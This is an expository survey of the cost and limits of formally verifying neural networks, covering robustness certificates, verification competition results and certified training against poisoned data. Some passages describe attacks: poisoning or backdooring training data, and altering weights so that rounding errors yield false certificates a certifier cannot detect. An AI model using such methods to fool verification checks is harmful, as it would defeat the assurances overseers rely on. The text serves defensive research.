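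The proof uses formulas that are either satisfiable or far from it, with at least a tenth of the brackets false under every setting. Telling these two kinds apart is already NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. A satisfiable formula with 6,000 brackets becomes a network whose output can reach 2,000, while one of the other kind gives at most 1,800. A safety limit of 1,900 leaves a margin of 100 on each side. Soltanalian's formulas imply that the noise shifts the output by at most about 52 on average. Both the margin and this bound grow in proportion to the number of brackets, so the chance that noise changes the answer falls exponentially.

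### Typical networks may be easier

The networks in these proofs encode difficult formulas, which nobody trains a network to do. A worst-case theorem shows that any complete method will be slow on some networks, but not that it will be slow on a particular network or on most networks that engineers build. Soltanalian notes that the noise theorem does not predict running times on trained networks, and Bournez and colleagues say the same of their own results.

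Verification may be easier in practice partly because many units never change state within the allowed inputs. If x lies between 0.6 and 1, then ReLU(x − ½) is always on, so a verifier can skip the case in which it is off. Interval arithmetic can often detect this with little computation. If it shows that 280 of a network's 300 units never change state, at most 2²⁰ on/off patterns remain, or about a million. Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore or discard many ReLUs.

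A verifier can also be fast if it does not have to be complete. For Bollig's network with inputs between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] for the first unit and [0, 1] for each of the others, so the output lies within [0 + 0 − 1, 2 + 1 − 0] = [−1, 3]. One pass through the network proves that the output never exceeds 3. It cannot prove the true limit of 1, because interval arithmetic ignores how the units depend on each other, just as it ignores that both terms in x − x are the same.

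### How much testing can prove

Testing offers a weaker guarantee, which limits how often failures happen without ruling them out. Suppose a program fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of N trials without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives

N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N. This result, called the rule of three, means that N trials without a failure support a 95% upper bound of about 3/N on the probability of failure. After 300 such trials, for example, the bound is about 1%, because a program that failed more than 1% of the time would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300.

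The same rule applies to continuous operation. With a constant failure rate of r per hour, the chance of surviving T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when T ≈ 3/r. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a target that aviation uses for its most serious failures, a system must run without failing for about 3 billion hours, which is about 340,000 years, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running continuously. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If developers then change the program to fix the fault, they can't simply count the earlier hours as tests of the new version.

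The tests must also resemble real use. A million random images without an error support a bound of three errors per million for images drawn the same way, but an attacker may still be able to find an image that causes an error. A network built from a formula with 100 variables may have only one dangerous input among about 10³⁰ combinations of zeros and ones, and random testing would almost certainly miss it.

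In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot demonstrate the low failure rates that life-critical systems require. They concluded that models that extrapolate from the falling failure rate as developers find and fix bugs also need far too much testing.

Butler and Finelli argued that redundant versions of a program do not reduce the testing needed, because ruling out rare failures shared between versions takes as much testing as the original problem. Suppose three teams write separate versions, each of which fails in one hour out of 100,000, and the system follows the majority. Supporting that figure for each version takes only 300,000 hours of testing. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail in the same hour with probability of about 3 × (10⁻⁵)²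 = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. But if one failure in a thousand affects two versions at once, the system's failure rate is at least about 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 30 times higher.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students write 27 versions of one program, ran each on a million test cases, and reported in 1986 that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different programmers can make similar mistakes, especially in handling the same difficult inputs.

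Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993, by asking what a rational observer should believe after testing. If the observer starts out regarding all failure rates as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure the chance of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without a failure has an even chance of running another thousand without one. Its chance of running another billion hours without a failure is only about one in a million.

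An observer may start with more knowledge than this, for example from the developers' record on similar systems. A simple way to include it is to count it as b additional failure-free hours, replacing t with t + b in the formula. But if testing provides 10,000 of the 3 billion hours required, prior knowledge has to supply more than 99.999% of the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining different kinds of evidence can support stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims strong enough to meet these targets for complex software.

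Prior knowledge helps more if it concerns whether a program has any faults. If engineers are justifiably 99% sure that a program has none, the chance that its failure rate exceeds one in a billion hours is at most 1%, even without testing. A formal proof can justify much of that confidence, but someone still has to judge how likely the specification, or another part of the trusted base, is to be wrong.

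Littlewood and John Rushby applied this idea to redundancy in 2012. They considered a protection system with two channels, either of which can shut down a plant safely. One is complex, and about 30,000 trials support a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand. The other is simple enough that engineers put the chance of it containing any fault at 1 in 100. If both figures are right, the system fails on at most one demand in a million. Multiplying the figures allows for the worst case, in which a faulty simple channel fails every time the complex one does, so the result does not depend on the channels failing independently.

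## Measured cost of certifying a neural network's outputs

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks, so researchers have to measure how long verification takes on trained ones. Most measurements concern robustness, meaning that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within some distance ε of a given one. For a photograph, those inputs might be all the images that differ from it by at most 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel. Certifying a single input can take anywhere from about two forward passes (ordinary evaluations of the network) to many millions.

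### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies interval arithmetic layer by layer. It can store each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds biases b, the new centres and radii are

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two limits gives the limits of its output. Each layer needs two matrix products instead of one, and Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, accordingly put the cost at two forward passes.

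Bollig's network for the larger of two numbers shows how loose the result can be. It computes

N(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b)

Suppose a and b now lie between 0 and 1, so the second unit outputs b and the third outputs 0. Both inputs have centre ½ and radius ½, so a − b has centre 0 and radius ½ + ½ = 1. The first unit's output lies in [0, 1], and adding the interval for b gives [0, 2]. The true range of the sum is [0, 1], because a − b can reach 1 only when b is 0.

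Such errors can compound. Rotating a square by 45 degrees and enclosing it in a new upright box makes the sides √2 times as long, and the next rotation enlarges the box again. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) give an example in which each step rotates a state, shrinks it by about 15% and adds a disturbance smaller than ε. The state's length never exceeds 4.7ε, but after 100 steps the interval radius is about 200 million ε.

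Developers can train a network to keep its intervals narrow. Xie and Alanwar found that in small text classifiers with ordinary training, IBP typically overestimated the effect of a tiny disturbance by a factor of 508 to 178,000, depending on the model. Training with IBP reduced the factor to about 2. But in their first training study, models trained this way classified 62–68% of film reviews correctly, compared with 86–91% for ordinary models.

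### Linear relaxation

The CROWN family of methods encloses each unit between two straight lines instead of two constants, so later layers can still use the way the units depend on the input. If the input u of a ReLU lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit h, then

λu ≤ ReLU(u) ≤ h(u − l)/(h − l)

for any slope λ from 0 to 1. In the example, u = a − b lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(a − b) is at most (a − b + 1)/2. Adding b gives

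N(a, b) ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + b = (a + b + 1)/2 ≤ 3/2

Half of b cancels, and the upper bound falls from 2 to 1.5.

To find such a formula, CROWN starts at an output and works backwards, replacing each unit with one of its lines until only the network's inputs remain. This takes about as much computation as one or two forward passes. But the lines for each unit depend on the limits l and h of its input, and full CROWN finds those with a separate backward pass for every hidden unit. A network with 300 hidden units therefore needs hundreds of passes, although most of them cross only part of the network. A faster variant, CROWN-IBP, computes the limits with interval arithmetic instead. Another, α-CROWN, repeats the calculation many times to search for the best slopes λ.

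CROWN's extra computation can produce a certificate where IBP produces none. Xie and Alanwar tested recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, by perturbing a single word. When that word was 64 words from the end, IBP certified none of the test documents. CROWN certified all of them, but each bound took 160–181 seconds on networks with only two layers of width 64. CROWN-IBP sometimes did worse than plain IBP. On models trained with IBP, it certified 9–48% of documents, while IBP certified 38.5–59%.

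### Branch and bound

If the bounds are too loose to settle a question, a verifier can split it into cases. The only undecided unit in the example is ReLU(a − b). If it is on, the output is (a − b) + b = a. If it is off, the output is b. Neither a nor b can exceed 1, so checking two cases proves the exact limit of 1, which neither IBP nor CROWN found. The verifier must cancel the b terms in the first case, because bounding a − b and b separately would still give a limit of 2.

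Each further undecided unit can double the number of cases, so nobody can predict how long the search will take. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds for thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU). In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) ran the tool on a classifier of handwritten digits with six layers and 256 units per layer. Ten rounds of splitting produced 49,888 cases to bound.

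### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise on each pixel is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and one class wins with probability at least p, where p is more than ½. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that the most common answer then stays the same for every change to the input shorter than

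R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

A finite sample gives only a lower limit on p. If all N copies receive the same class, then the chance of any other class is at most about 6.9/N with 99.9% confidence, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. With 1,000 copies, the largest possible radius is 2.5σ. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which raises the maximum to 3.8σ, an increase of only about half for a hundred times the computation.

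The method needs 100,000 forward passes regardless of how many units are undecided, and it works for a network of any design. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues correctly classified and certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. However, the guarantee is statistical and covers the majority vote rather than the original network. Relying on it also requires running many noisy copies of the input through the network for every ordinary prediction.

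### The 2025 verification competition

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers on shared problems. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that eight teams entered and one withdrew during the evaluation. The competition had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half the teams had voted for, and 9 extended ones. Each team chose one of three equally priced cloud machines. Two had a GPU, with 16 or 24 GB of memory, and the third had 64 virtual processors and no GPU. Each benchmark's proposers set its time limits, which could total at most six hours. For example, the limit per problem was 20 seconds for sentence classifiers and 100 seconds for several sets of image classifiers.

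The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems (95%) and 606 of the 749 extended ones (81%). A tool solves a problem by proving the property or by finding a counterexample, and 1,493 of the winner's regular solutions were proofs. The sentence classifiers make up 40% of the regular problems, and the winner solved 92% of the rest.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
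|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16 (images) | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The table gives the winner's results on six benchmarks. A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every problem on the largest network, where some properties allow only a single pixel to change. It failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, though the proposers had removed the easy problems.

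The ACAS Xu networks are the 300-unit networks that Katz and colleagues studied. In 2017, checking their properties took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools checked the same properties and solved all 186 problems within the 116-second limit for each. One of them, nnenum, took between 1.3 and 2 seconds on several problems. A forward pass through such a network takes about 26,000 operations, or perhaps 10 microseconds on an ordinary processor, so even these proofs took at least as long as 100,000 forward passes.

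Some verifiers were also unsound, reporting proofs of false properties. One benchmark consisted of 50 problems with hidden counterexamples, so none of the properties could be correctly proved. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported proofs of 12, and CORA reported proofs of 18. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported that 190 of the 200 properties were true, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29.

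### More processors and longer contexts

Verifiers often run out of GPU memory before they run out of time. In June 2026 Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of spreading the work over two GPUs. One of them, tensor parallelism, divides both the weights and the calculation. For a network with a single hidden layer and 1.1 billion weights, it cut peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB per GPU. But for deeper networks, their version had to use interval bound propagation for some of the intermediate bounds. On a network with six layers of 256 units, this shifted the final bounds by more than 700, which would make them useless for most purposes.

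The other approach, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights and assembles one complete matrix at a time. The bounds were identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide networks. It saved no memory in branch and bound, where the weights take up a tiny part of the total. The digit classifier has about 1.5 MB of weights, but the slopes for its many cases filled about 1.5 GB. The experiments measured memory but not speed, so they don't show how much faster verification would be on many processors.

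Long inputs cause a separate difficulty. Most verifiers for models that read text process every position, so the cost grows with the length of the text. In November 2026 Xie and Alanwar published certificates whose cost does not depend on the length of the context, the text that comes before the document to be classified. They work for certain recurrent models, including Mamba, that update each number h in their memory by the rule

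h′ = ah + u

where a lies between 0 and 1 and u depends on the latest words. Suppose a is 0.9 and a disturbance can change u by up to 0.1. The interval's radius then follows r′ = 0.9r + 0.1, which gives 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on. It never exceeds 1, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. One short calculation therefore covers a context of any length.

In tests on film reviews, each certificate took 0.1 to 0.65 seconds on one processor thread. For models with ordinary training, at most 0.5% of reviews received certificates that hold however often a context passage repeats, even under minute disturbances. Xie and Alanwar then made the certificate part of the training. One type of model reached 84% accuracy, and 72% of reviews received certificates that hold however often the passage repeats and whichever words an attacker replaces with listed synonyms. But these models have short memories and retained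 no detectable trace of a review after 4,096 neutral words. Mamba's accuracy fell below 78% in two of three training runs.

The certificates also provide little information about varied contexts. The method certified 76–86% of reviews when the context could contain only one neutral word, repeated any number of times, but none when the context could contain any sequence drawn from eight words.

### How far these networks are from frontier models

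The leading AI companies do not publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released openly in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. It is about 7,000 times the size of the largest network in the 2025 competition and 13 million times the size of the competition's small vision transformers, which are closer in design to a language model. The recurrent models of November 2026 have only two layers.

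A method based on Lipschitz constants scales further. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the gap between the scores of two classes can change as the input changes. If the winning class leads another by m, and

m > Lε

then no change of length up to ε can reverse their order. With a lead of 0.9, L = 2 and ε = 0.3, for example, the lead can shrink by at most 0.6. Once someone has computed the constants for a network, each certificate requires one forward pass and a comparison per class. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that recent work has applied this kind of certification to models with billions of parameters.

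Even that leaves a gap of a hundredfold or more, and the properties checked are much simpler than the ones people want from a frontier model. It is easy to specify that a label must not change when pixels change slightly, but nobody has a comparably precise specification of a harmful answer. The competition's sentence benchmark avoids this problem by verifying a 4,000-parameter classifier, which receives each sentence as a list of 30 numbers. The proof does not cover the language model that produces those numbers.

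### Why a certificate may fail on a real machine

Most certificates describe a network that calculates with exact numbers, whereas computers round. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so it cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, or 16,777,217, and rounds it to 2²⁴. As a result,

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0 but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 = 1

when the computer works from left to right. In the 64-bit format both sums equal 1. The order of additions can depend on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs in a batch, so the same network can give different outputs on different machines. The organisers of VNN-COMP ran into this in 2025, when some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. They published a second set of results that allowed a tolerance of one in a million, and under that rule they marked 19 of NNV's CIFAR-100 proofs as wrong.

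Rounding every interval outwards guarantees that the interval contains the exact answer, but a deployed network may compute something else. In the example, a verifier that adds in the second order obtains the interval [1, 1], which excludes the 0 that another machine produces. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and found that none of the verifiers they tested was sound for deployed networks. They showed that interval arithmetic is sound if the machine always adds in the same order and the verifier uses the same order and precision as the machine, but many GPU programs do not fix the order.

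Researchers had already found false certificates. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) describes an efficient search for inputs that contradict a verifier's claims. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports a misclassified image inside the certified radius of an unaltered test image.

Rounding errors matter more if someone has tampered with the network. Murray examined three image classifiers with a formally verified certifier that calculates exactly. In the original networks, a search for false certificates found them only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and found none at the radii researchers normally use, from 0.141 to 0.3. Murray then altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors. The certifier could not detect this change, which reduced each network's accuracy by less than two percentage points. At the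 normal radii, the search now found that at least 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of the three networks' certificates were false.

Murray addresses this by requiring a larger lead, enough to cover both Lε and the most that rounding could change the scores anywhere within the radius. The check still takes milliseconds per input. It loses few certificates except on the CIFAR-10 image set, where measuring the rounding errors in advance with 64-bit arithmetic recovers most of the loss. Murray proved the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python program that has not been proved correct.

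## Measured cost of certifying the bounds of a training update

A certificate for a trained network takes the network's parameters as given. But training is a computation too, and an error or an attack in the training data can change the parameters and so affect every later output. In its simplest form, training repeats the update

θ′ = θ − η·g

where θ is the list of parameters, η is the step size and g is the gradient, which tells how fast the model's error grows as each parameter increases. Developers usually average g over a batch of training examples. Executing the update takes one forward pass per example and one backward pass, which works through the layers in reverse to find the gradient.

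Certifying the update means enclosing every θ′ that the allowed changes to the data could produce. Trying every possible dataset is rarely practical. With 128 training examples, there are 128 ways to flip one label, about 230 trillion ways to flip ten, and infinitely many ways to alter a measurement slightly. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) points out that finding tight bounds on the trained model is at least as hard as any problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which also includes the search for backdoors. Researchers therefore enclose the set of reachable parameters, usually with one interval per parameter.

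### Abstract Gradient Training

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that computes these intervals alongside ordinary training. Training starts from known parameter values, so every interval begins with width zero. The method then repeats four steps for each update.

It begins by bounding the forward pass. Unlike in a fixed network, the weights may now vary as well as the inputs. If a layer's weights have centres W and radii R, and its inputs have centres μ and radii r, then its outputs, before the biases, have centres Wμ and radii

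r′ = (|W| + R)r + R|μ|

With R = 0 this is the rule for a fixed network.

The next step bounds each parameter's gradient on each example. The output intervals give an interval for the slope of the error, and a backward pass in interval arithmetic turns that interval into one for each gradient.

The method then bounds the batch average according to which changes the user wants to allow. Suppose a batch has four examples, and the upper limits on one parameter's gradient are 1, 2, 3 and 6. If any one example may be missing, the average is at most (2 + 3 + 6)/3, or about 3.67. If an attacker may replace one example with anything, the new gradient could be arbitrarily large, so training has to clip every gradient between −κ and κ. With κ = 10, the average is at most (2 + 3 + 6 + 10)/4 = 5.25. If the attacker can only alter up to n examples slightly, the method adds the n largest increases that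 such alterations could cause.

Finally, the method enlarges the parameter set. The lowest new value combines the lowest old value with the highest gradient, and the highest new value does the reverse:

θ_low′ = θ_low − η·g_high and θ_high′ = θ_high − η·g_low

If the intervals before an update contain every reachable parameter value, the intervals after it do too, so they remain sound through any number of updates. After the last update, the user can bound the model's answer to a question over all parameter values in the final intervals, much as for a fixed network.

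The enclosure is larger than necessary, partly because the method picks the worst examples separately for each parameter, while a real attacker would have to choose the same examples for all of them. The guarantee holds only for training that starts from the same parameters, reads the data in the same order and keeps the same step sizes, batch sizes and number of updates. It also assumes that the developer ran this training, which takes a different kind of proof to establish.

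### Poisoned data, deleted data and privacy

An attacker who poisons training data may want to ruin a model, change its answers to particular questions, or plant a backdoor. If every parameter setting in the enclosure gives the right answer to a question, no attack within the allowed changes could have made the model answer it wrongly. Certified accuracy is the share of test questions with such a proof. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also alters the question, so the certificate must cover changes to the input too.

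The same calculation can help a company that must delete people's data on request, because retraining a model after each request is expensive. If a certificate shows that removing any 50 examples and retraining would leave an answer unchanged, the company can keep giving that answer until it has received more than 50 requests. But the certificate doesn't cover the model's parameters, which still depend on the deleted data.

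Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person's record from a model's answers. It requires that replacing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. For a yes-or-no answer, a provider can achieve this by adding random noise to the model's score, which lies between 0 and 1. If the provider must assume that one record could move the score from one end of that range to the other, the standard noise has a scale of 1/ε, or 0.5 for ε = 2.

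A certificate can justify less noise. If it proves that an answer stays the same when any n examples are replaced, noise of a different type is sufficient, with scale

(6/ε)·e^(−εn/6)

For ε = 2 and n = 15, this is about 0.02. Sosnin and colleagues report accuracy close to the noise-free model's at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the standard method needs. The provider must compute a separate enclosure for each n, and one of the researchers' experiments used every n from 1 to 100.

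### Why the intervals grow

An example with one parameter shows how the enclosure can become useless. A model predicts wx from an input x, and its error on a label y is ½(wx − y)². The only training example has x = 2, and its label may lie anywhere in [2.9, 3.1]. The gradient is

g = x(wx − y) = 4w − 2y

Training starts at w = 1 with a step size of 0.1. The gradient lies in [−2.2, −1.8], so the first update gives w in [1.18, 1.22]. This range is exact because the starting value is known.

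For the second update, interval arithmetic puts the gradient in [4 × 1.18 − 6.2, 4 × 1.22 − 5.8] = [−1.48, −0.92]. Subtracting a tenth of it gives

[1.18 + 0.092, 1.22 + 0.148] = [1.272, 1.368]

The true range is narrower. Collecting the terms in w gives

w′ = w − 0.1(4w − 2y) = 0.6w + 0.2y

so the second update actually produces values in [0.6 × 1.18 + 0.58, 0.6 × 1.22 + 0.62] = [1.288, 1.352].

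As with x − x, interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of w, here as the starting point and inside the gradient, as independent. Its upper limit of 1.368 combines a starting point of 1.22 with the gradient for w = 1.18, but w cannot have both values at once.

If W is the width of the range before an update, interval arithmetic gives a new width of 1.4W + 0.04, while the true width becomes 0.6W + 0.04.

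| Updates | Width by interval arithmetic | True width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.096 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.099 |
| 20 | 84 | 0.100 |

The true width settles at 0.1, because 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.04 = 0.1, but the computed interval keeps growing. After three updates it is [1.305, 1.479], and the next gradient lies in [−0.98, 0.12]. That range includes both negative and positive values, so the bounds no longer determine whether w should rise or fall.

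The same problem affects larger models. In *FullCert*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) show that subtracting one interval from another always adds their radii, so a parameter's interval can never shrink during training. They also show that, in a simplified setting with a single best solution, the bounds start to diverge once the parameter interval overlaps the range of best values. They conclude that fewer updates give tighter bounds.

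In the example, a single update with a step size of 0.25 gives w = y/2, which minimises the error for any label. Interval arithmetic then returns the exact bounds, [1.45, 1.55]. Ten updates with a step size of 0.1 give nearly the same w, but the interval is 28 times as wide.

Rewriting the update as 0.6w + 0.2y would also solve the problem here. But in a network with several layers, each parameter's gradient depends on many other parameters through products and ReLUs, so the update has no comparably simple formula.

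### Overhead of the interval methods

An interval operation can take four times the work of an ordinary one. However, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) report in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* that Abstract Gradient Training typically takes less than twice as long as standard training.

FullCert also uses intervals, and its certificates cover changes to the test input as well as to the training data. On Two-Moons, a toy set of points in two interleaving half circles, training a two-layer network for 100 epochs (passes through the data) took 7.6 seconds with bounds and 0.5 without, about 15 times as long. On MNIST 1/7, the ones and sevens from a standard set of handwritten digits, an epoch took 2 seconds with bounds and 0.38 without, about 5 times as long. Lorenz and colleagues attribute part of the overhead to their software library, which is less optimised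 than PyTorch, the standard library they compared it with. Their library also does not round intervals outwards, so rounding errors could in principle make a certificate false.

Low overheads are of little use if the intervals are too wide to prove anything. With three-layer networks trained from random starting values, FullCert reached a certified accuracy of 75% on Two-Moons and 60% on MNIST 1/7, where guessing would be right half the time. These results allowed changes of only 0.001 per coordinate and 0.0001 per pixel, respectively. In a separate test with two-layer networks on Two-Moons, certified accuracy fell from 82.2% to 36.7% when the allowed change rose from 0.001 to 0.1. Larger networks helped only up to a point, as FullCert certified 79% of points with 30 units per layer but only 63% with 40.

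Sosnin and colleagues applied Abstract Gradient Training to larger datasets, but they trained small models, or only the last layers of bigger ones, for few epochs.

| Task | What the certified training adjusted | Epochs | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | Network with one hidden layer of 50 units | 1 | Up to 10,000 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Linear model on 32 features | 3 | 60,000 |
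| Retinal scans | Final dense layer of an image network | 2 | 6,000 |
| Steering angles for a car | Dense layers of an image network | 2 | 10,000 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | One hidden layer of 100 units on features from GPT-2 | 3 | 100,000 |

The digit batches contained the whole training set, and the film-review batch size exceeded the 40,000 reviews available, so each of these models received only three updates. Large batches also help by reducing the influence of each poisoned example. If training clips gradients to between −10 and 10, replacing one example can change the average gradient by up to 5 in a batch of four, but only up to 0.002 in a batch of 10,000.

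The researchers trained a network to separate normal from abnormal retinal scans without showing it one rare condition, then adjusted its last layer on batches of 6,000 images, half of which showed that condition. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy when up to about 600 of those 3,000 images were allowed to have the wrong label. With more wrong labels allowed, the certificate could not rule out that the extra training had made the network worse. Backdoors were much harder to rule out. Even with clean training data, allowing changes of 0.009 to each pixel of the test image brought certified accuracy below 50%.

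Deep partition aggregation, a different approach by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote, so one poisoned example can change only one vote. On the digits, it certified more answers than Abstract Gradient Training in every case that Sosnin and colleagues compared, but with 3,000 models it took about 20 hours rather than a few seconds. It also changes the model that users receive, whereas Abstract Gradient Training can analyse an existing training procedure without changing it, except that it needs clipping if attackers can insert arbitrary examples.

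Straight-line bounds, which CROWN uses for fixed networks, take more computation than intervals. For a network with m layers of n units, the work per example grows as m²n³, compared with mn² for intervals. The straight-line bounds were tighter for deep networks but sometimes looser for shallow, wide ones, so Sosnin and colleagues computed both and kept the tighter limit for each parameter.

### Exact bounds on each update

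MIBP-Cert avoids the double counting by encoding the whole update as a single optimisation problem. The constraints describe the forward pass, the gradient and the subtraction, using a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU and products of unknown weights and inputs. For each parameter, a solver finds the lowest and highest values that satisfy all the constraints. In the one-parameter example, this would give the true range after every update.

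A network with two inputs, 20 hidden units and two outputs has 102 parameters, so each update requires solving 204 problems, two for each parameter. In the first two updates on Two-Moons, the solver explored 4 cases with a batch of 10 and an allowed change of 0.01, and 174,552 cases with a batch of 100 and an allowed change of 0.1.

Lorenz and colleagues compared the methods on Two-Moons with networks of this size.

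| Method | Seconds per epoch, change of 0.0001 | Certified accuracy, change of 0.0001 | Change of 0.001 | Change of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullCert | 0.01 | 83.9% | 82.2% | 71.5% |
| Abstract Gradient Training with CROWN | 0.04 | 83.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% |
| MIBP-Cert | 19 | 83.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |

More than a thousand times the computation brought no improvement for the smaller changes, but for a change of 0.01 it raised certified accuracy by about ten percentage points. MIBP-Cert's results also probably vary less between runs, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points compared with 11.2 for FullCert. The printed figure for MIBP-Cert is 0.06, which is probably a fraction, because an average of 81.4% with 200 test points per run cannot have a standard deviation as small as 0.06 percentage points.

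MIBP-Cert's gain over FullCert varies on other small datasets. For breast cancer diagnosis from 30 measurements, MIBP-Cert certified 94% of test cases at a change of 0.001, compared with 83% for FullCert. At a change of 0.01, it certified 51%, compared with 38% for FullCert. For distinguishing three species of iris, the gain was four percentage points at both sizes of change tested.

Exact constraints can also describe errors that intervals represent poorly. Lorenz and colleagues used a survey of 714 people over 50 to train and test a model that predicted how often people visit a doctor. They asked whether its predictions would change if participants had overstated their mental health by one level. With MIBP-Cert, they proved that 91.5% of the test predictions would stay the same. The model was right only 56.3% of the time, even when the answers were assumed to be accurate.

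The time per epoch rises quickly with the size of the network. One epoch took 0.75 seconds with 27 parameters and 27.7 seconds with 152, so a network with about 5.6 times as many parameters took about 37 times as long.

Lorenz and colleagues argue that exact updates keep the bounds stable, and they saw no divergence in their experiments. But MIBP-Cert still stores a separate interval for each parameter between updates, and this alone can make the bounds diverge. Consider a linear model with three inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, where every pair has a correlation of 0.9. With a step size of 0.1, each parameter's new value is 0.9 times its old value, minus 0.09 times each of the other two, plus a term that depends on the labels. If all three intervals have width W, the exact range of the new value has width

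(0.9 + 0.09 + 0.09)W = 1.08W

plus the contribution of any uncertainty in the labels. The intervals therefore keep growing even though training converges for every allowed set of labels.

### Exact bounds on the whole of training

Treating several updates as one problem preserves the connections between parameters. Sosnin and colleagues tested this on a model with 10 parameters, trained in 14 updates on 128 examples, one of which might have a flipped label. The table gives the combined width of the ten final intervals and the running time.

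| Method | Combined width | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear relaxation of all 14 updates | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Exact constraints, one update at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Exact constraints, five updates at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact constraints, all 14 updates | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Exact constraints on each update removed less than half of the width of the bounds. Solving all 14 updates together reduced the width by a factor of 22 but took about 1,500 times as long as interval arithmetic. Splitting training into blocks of five updates was slower than solving all 14 at once and gave looser bounds.

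The researchers retrained the model with each of the 128 possible label flips and confirmed that the limits from the full problem were exact, since some flip reached each one. All 128 retrainings would take less than five minutes even if each took as long as the interval calculation, so trying every case is the fastest exact method for a single flip. The solver is worthwhile only when there are too many possible datasets to try, and larger models or longer training may then make the exact problem infeasible to solve.

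### Choosing the safe region first

Developers can also find a region in which every parameter setting meets the specification and then force each update to stay inside it, instead of calculating which parameters an update might produce. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues do this in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) for models that must learn new tasks without losing performance on old ones. The guarantee does not depend on the new data or the training method.

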